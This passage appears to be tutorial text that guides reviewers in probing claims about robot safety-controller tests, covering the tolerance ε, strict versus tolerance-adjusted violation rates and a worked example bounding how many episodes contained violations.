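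- Where does ε come from, and did the evaluator fix it before the test?
- Is the rate a share of episodes or of time steps, and how long is an episode?
- What is the strict rate for the same runs?
- How deep was the deepest violation, and how long did the longest one last?
- What does the guarantee promise, and if it has an allowance m, how large is it?
- How many independent episodes did the test include, and in how many did the machine come near its limit?
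- Did ε influence the training or the choice of controller?

The question about the strict rate is usually the easiest to answer, because if the logs still exist, the authors only have to score them again with ε = 0. If they have the logs and won't do this, the reviewer has reason to be suspicious.

If the authors can't answer, the reviewer can still draw some conclusions. Suppose they report "0.0045% of time steps" and can add only that the test had 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps. Then 45 steps went deeper than ε, and they occurred in between 1 and 45 episodes, or 0.1% to 4.5% of the total. The strict rate is at least 0.1% of episodes and could be 100%.

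These 45 steps refute a guarantee of strict invariance for the robot as tested, unless ε is smaller than the instrument's error. They also refute a guarantee with an allowance if ε is at least m plus the instrument's error. If the authors don't know m, they have no depth to compare the violations with, and the reviewer should ask them to remove the claim that the test confirms the theorem.

A tolerance-adjusted rate of zero supports a stronger conclusion if the authors know ε and fixed it in advance. In that case, no recorded violation was deeper than ε, and the number of independent episodes sets an upper bound on how often deeper ones are likely to occur. But the strict rate could still be 100%, as it would be for the robot that always stops 19 mm too close.

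If a paper doesn't give the tolerance ε a physical value, readers can't tell how deep the violations could have been, even when the reported rate is zero. The paper may still show that one controller did better than another under the same scoring rule, although a different tolerance could reverse the order. If the logs are gone, the authors have to repeat the test to find the strict rate, which counts every violation.
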